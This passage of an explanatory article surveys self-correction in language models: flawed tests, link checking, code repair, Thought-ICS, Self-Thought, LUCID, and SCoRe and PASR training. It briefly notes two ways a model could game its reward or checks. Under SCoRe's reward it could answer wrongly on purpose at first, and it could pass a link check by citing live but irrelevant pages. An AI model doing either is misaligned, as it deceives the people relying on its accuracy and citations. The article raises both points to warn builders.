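Suppose a refiner has 1,000 programs to check, of which 700 work. Without a test, it reviews them all, fixes 40% of the faulty ones and breaks 10% of the working ones. With a test, it receives only the programs that failed the test. It still fixes 40% of the faulty ones it receives, but it breaks 80% of any working ones, because the prompt labels them as failures.

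| Evidence | Programs revised | Fixed | Broken | $c$ | $\gamma$ | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 120 | 70 | 40% | 10% | 75% |
| Complete test | 300 | 120 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 82% |
| Test that misses 100 faulty programs and rejects 50 working ones | 250 | 80 | 40 | 27% | 6% | 74% |

The flawed test gives a slightly worse result than no test.

Both kinds of flaw are easy to introduce. A year is a leap year if it divides by 4, except for century years that don't divide by 400. A test that checks only 2023 and 2024 will pass a program that lacks the century rule and so gets 1900 wrong. If the test's writer believes 1900 was a leap year, the test will reject a correct program, and a refiner that relies on it will delete the century rule. Liangming Pan, who studies self-correction, says in *Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Communications of the ACM) that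 "the hardest part is how to get very accurate feedback".

### Checking references

Web addresses suit this approach because a program can test whether a page loads. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the addresses that ten models and research agents gave as sources. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses had probably never existed, because the page didn't load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no copy.

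Three models then received a checking program and 435 questions from experts. The program classifies a web address as live, dead but archived, probably invented, or unknown. The models could check their addresses, replace the bad ones and check again.

| Model | Dead links before | Dead links after | Average rounds | Addresses classed as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.5 | 19.7% |
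| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 1.6 | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 4.1 | 20.2% |

The test doesn't show whether the unknown addresses work. Many belong to sites that have paywalls or block automated visits. When the researchers opened 600 of them in a real browser, 89% were live or existed behind a block, and 11% were dead. If the final answers contain unknown addresses at the rates in the table, about 3% of GPT-5.1's and Claude's links were still dead after correction, and about 1% of Gemini's. The rates before correction would also be higher. Treating every unknown address as dead would be worse than leaving them in, since it would remove about eight good links for each dead one.

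Some of the improvement may come from citing less. In the researchers' larger survey, GPT-5.1 gave 46 web addresses per question, compared with 11 here. The check also can't show whether a page supports the claim it is cited for, so a model could pass by replacing a dead link with a live but irrelevant one.

In a preliminary run with the smaller GPT-5-nano, 7.5% of the links in the final answers still didn't work. The model called the checker but then proposed the same flagged addresses again, and 48 invented addresses remained, some after as many as 14 rounds. Having a program rather than the model delete flagged addresses can prevent this.

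### Repairing code from test results

Repair from test results is worthwhile only if it beats fresh attempts that use the same tests. It didn't in Verma's experiment with small Qwen models, and the result also held for another family, DeepSeek-Coder. Showing a model its failed program did the most harm where first attempts were weakest, with a loss of 13.8 points for a model that solved 20% of tasks at the first try and 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. Prompt length doesn't seem to be the cause, because lengthening the prompt with solutions to other tasks made no significant difference.

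İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, studied harder cases using three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment covered 290 model-task pairs in which all eight earlier attempts had failed. Each condition allowed four more attempts, and a program had to pass both the public and hidden tests.

| Added to the original task | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 26 |
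| The failed program | 8 |
| The failed program and generic bullet points | 11 |
| The failed program and facts from running it | 26 |

The test facts offset the harm of showing the failed program, but the model did no better than with fresh attempts. In a small separate sample, real facts did worse than generic points instead of better. Test output didn't significantly help Verma's models either, so the evidence on whether small models use such facts is mixed.

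Larger models do better at repair. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* compared up to four rounds of repair after a first attempt with five fresh attempts, on the 164 short tasks of HumanEval:

| Model | Solved with repair | Solved with fresh attempts | Tokens, repair | Tokens, fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |
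| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |

The two methods differ in accuracy by at most six tasks, and they used different temperatures. The paper's conclusion that repair always uses fewer tokens seems to rest on an unfair comparison. Repair stops as soon as a program passes, while the totals for fresh attempts appear to include all five attempts for every task. Llama 3.3 70B solved 136 tasks on the first try, so stopping at the first success would take at most 276 fresh attempts instead of 820. At the same average length, those attempts would use about 78,000 tokens, fewer than repair used. By the same estimate, fresh attempts would use fewer tokens than repair for all four models.

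The success of repair also depends on the kind of error. Across seven models, repair fixed about 77% of errors in which a program used an undefined name, but only about 45% of those in which it ran and gave a wrong result. A wrong result shows that the program has a bug but, unlike an error message that names the undefined variable, doesn't show what to change. The paper suggests repairing the errors that are easy to diagnose and drawing new samples for the rest.

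Real software problems often come without complete tests, so a model may have to write them. *ExecCritic* (2026) trained one model to write tests and another to repair code, and evaluated them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The repair model resolved 68.3% of the issues on its first attempt, 72.6% after revising with the generated tests, and 77.6% when it had the benchmark's own tests. The generated tests produced less than half the gain of the benchmark's tests. Running a generated test gives outside evidence of what a program does, but the expected result is still a model's guess.

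None of these comparisons between repair and fresh attempts includes a leading 2026 model. A builder who tests such a model should give both methods the same token budget and keep some tests hidden for the final score.

### Finding the faulty step

If most of a solution is right, the model can keep the good part and redo the rest. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* describes a method called Thought-ICS for doing this:

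1. The model writes its solution one step at a time, so that each step is a separate unit.
2. A check decides whether the final answer is right.
3. If it isn't, the model names the first faulty step.
4. A program deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there.
5. The process repeats until the answer passes or the rounds run out.

The second draft for the bakery problem gets the first two calculations right but mistakenly stops at 48 rolls. The model could keep those calculations and add the missing division.

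The feedback comes from outside the model only if step 2 uses outside evidence. When the verdict came from known answers, the method produced gains of 15% to 31% across eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. The models still had to find the faulty step themselves. They kept only sound steps in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 67% when they worked from ordinary continuous text.

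The next attempt was 2.7 times as likely to succeed when the kept steps were sound. Removing the error probably helps, but a model may also find errors more easily on problems it is close to solving. The comparison with ordinary text shows that separate steps help. Showing that resuming beats starting again would require fresh attempts that use the same known answers.

When the model judges its own answers, the method has no outside evidence. A version that passes the model's criticism to later steps matched or beat Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification for all models with at least 14 billion parameters. But a model that wrongly rejects good answers will still lose some of them.

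### Describing the task before revising

*Beyond Output Critique* presents Self-Thought, a method in which the model describes the problem instead of criticizing its answer. The model answers, writes a general description of the task with its variables and rules, and then solves the problem again using that description and its first answer. All the feedback comes from the model itself.

On the Game of 24, one revision raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 38.8% to 87.8%. The model fixed 83% of its wrong answers and broke 5% of its right ones. The reasoning model o3-mini gained only 2 points, from 86.7% to 88.8%, because it broke about 11% of its right answers. This suggests that the description mainly supplies planning that a reasoning model already does. On two AIME exams, the full method did better than using the description prompt to produce an answer directly, so the extra step may help,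 though both exams are small.

In a variant called Distil-Thought, a model receives outside feedback in the form of a description that GPT-4o-mini wrote. The researchers chose the description at random from cases in which GPT-4o-mini had successfully corrected its answer, so the method needs known answers for a few examples. With this help, Llama-3.3-70B went from 19.4% to 100% on the Game of 24. Because the same description is reused across puzzles, it can't supply all their answers, but it may give a good procedure for solving them. If so, a builder could put that procedure in the first prompt and save a call.

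### Correcting a grader's strictness

Some pipelines use a model to decide which answers need revision. If that grader is too strict, it will send many right answers to the refiner. In Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026), in *LUCID*, the feedback is a statistical summary of a grader's mistakes, based on labels from human experts:

1. The grader marks steps in maths solutions as sound or unsound.
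2. A program compares its marks with expert labels, usually for about 1,000 steps.
3. If the grader's overall rate is clearly off, the program adds a summary to the prompt, such as the share of steps it accepted and the share that experts accepted.
4. The grader marks new steps with this summary in view.
5. The program keeps the new marks only if they bring the rate closer to the experts' on a fresh labelled sample.

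The expert labels are outside evidence, but the summary doesn't show which marks are wrong. The gap between GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate and the experts' shrank from 7.8 points to 0.9, and the model's accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7%. But the experts accepted 91.6% of the steps, so a grader that accepted everything would have scored higher while catching no errors. On a sample with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%, so the feedback made it less strict but not much better at telling sound steps from unsound ones.

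The checks in steps 3 and 5 are worth copying. On one balanced set of web tasks, the grader's rate was already almost right, and the feedback would have pushed it 38.6 points off without the check in step 3. On a set of logic problems, the check in step 5 discarded a pass that hadn't helped. Builders could test any second pass this way, first on a labelled sample and then on a fresh one.

### Training with two attempts

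Training can use outside evidence so that the model needs none when it answers a user. Later work usually starts from SCoRe, a method that Google DeepMind researchers presented in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024).

They first tried fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of corrections, which failed in two ways. One model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own, because training had changed the mistakes it made. Another, whose examples included pairs of correct answers, neither corrected wrong answers nor spoiled right ones, because it had learned to leave its first answer essentially unchanged.

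Ordinary reinforcement learning can cause the same collapse. On training problems, a model can earn full reward by giving a good first answer and copying it, so it has no need to learn correction. SCoRe guards against this in two stages:

1. The model earns a reward only for its second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can't succeed by improving the first answer and copying it.
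2. Both answers earn rewards, with a bonus for progress between them.

If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second answer in stage 2 earns

$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

With $\alpha = 2$, for example, the rewards are:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the second | Total for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 3 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
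| Right | Wrong | −2 | −1 |

In principle, the model could earn more by getting the first answer wrong on purpose, so anyone who copies this scheme should track first-answer accuracy. It didn't fall on MATH, and it fell only slightly on HumanEval, where the model was Gemini 1.0 Pro:

| Test | Model | First answer right | Second answer right | $c$ | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Original | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
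| MATH | SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |
| HumanEval | Original | 53.7% | 56.7% | 17.1% | 9.1% |
| HumanEval | SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 31.9% | 5.7% |

On MATH, SCoRe training mainly stopped the model from changing right answers to wrong ones. The paper's headline gain of 15.6 points is the difference between losing 11.2 points on revision before training and gaining 4.4 afterward. A more useful comparison for someone building a system is with the same model trained to answer once, which scored 61.8%. SCoRe's second answer scored 2.6 points higher but took two calls.

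SCoRe's corrections also raised accuracy more than independent sampling did at equal compute. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the solutions as first answers and half as corrections raised it by 10.5 points.

### Later training methods

Newer methods haven't solved collapse. *Beyond Output Critique* tested three from 2025 over five rounds of revision. One, STaSC, which fine-tunes a small model on its own corrections, turned three right answers wrong in the first round on AIME 2024. No answer changed between right and wrong in later rounds, and on AIME 2025 none did in any round. S²R, which uses reinforcement learning, fixed one answer and broke three in its first round on AIME 2024. These counts are tiny, but they give a builder little reason to expect a gain.

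*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to revise while it is still writing. The method, PASR, lets the model insert marked corrections into its reasoning and continue from the corrected version. A judge model scores the final answer against a reference, and the training program compares that score with the average for several answers written without such corrections. The model receives a bonus of 1 if its score is clearly better and a penalty of 1 if it is clearly worse. If the scores are about the same, the penalty is 0.5, which discourages pointless edits.

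Training raised Qwen3-8B's average score across ten tasks from 60.9 to 69.1, while the model wrote 41.6% fewer tokens. Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 55.9 to 61.7. Asking the untrained models to revise as they wrote lowered their averages to 51.4 and 40.2, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the gains. The reward design also matters, since Qwen2.5-7B averaged only 56.2 when every revision earned a bonus, whether or not it was useful.

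It is less clear how much of the gain comes from correction. Qwen3-8B improved by 14 points on reading comprehension but only 1.2 on MATH. Training with rewards for good answers might have helped even without any marked revisions. Han and colleagues report that PASR corrected 235 of 267 wrong answers in a sample, which is hard to reconcile with an average gain of 6 to 8 points.

Retraining SCoRe on the same general data for comparison raised Qwen3-8B's average to 64.0 but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's to 48.2. SCoRe's success with Gemini therefore doesn't carry over to every model and dataset.

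*ExecCritic* combined training with outside evidence. Training the repair model raised its first-attempt score from 61.2% to 68.3%, and using generated tests then added 4.3 points. The larger gain came from better first attempts, as it did for SCoRe on MATH. Training a model for one situation can also make it worse in another. After GPT-OSS-20B was taught to start again when given a wrong draft, it did worse when given a correct one.

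### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | Outside evidence when answering? | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair with a checker | A reliable test for each answer, and extra calls | Yes | Gaps in the test, or a model that ignores the results |
| Fresh attempts with a checker | The same test, and extra calls | Yes | The model never finds a right answer, or a wrong one passes |
| Thought-ICS | Many calls, and ideally a checker | Only with a checker | The model keeps a faulty step or rejects a right answer |
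| Self-Thought | Two extra calls | No | Little gain for models that already plan well |
| Distil-Thought | A description from another model, and a few known answers | Yes, but general advice only | The description doesn't fit the new task |
| LUCID | About 1,000 expert labels, and a second grading pass | Yes, but averages only | The grader can't tell right from wrong |
| SCoRe | A trainable model, many problems with known answers, and two calls per question | No | The second answer copies the first |
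| PASR | A trainable model, reference answers and a judge model | No | Pointless edits, or rewards from a poor judge |

A developer who has a reliable checker should start by generating new answers from scratch, which needs no special prompt, and then test whether revising earlier answers works better with the same amount of compute. Training a model to correct answers makes more sense when answers are easy to check during training but not while the model is responding to users.

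For many tasks, a checker can cover only part of the answer. The insurer could have a program compare every amount and deadline in a letter with the relevant clause of the policy. That would catch the 60-day deadline in the burst-pipe letter, but not the change from "may be covered" to "we cover". The program can send wrong figures back to the refiner automatically, but someone still has to check the promises.
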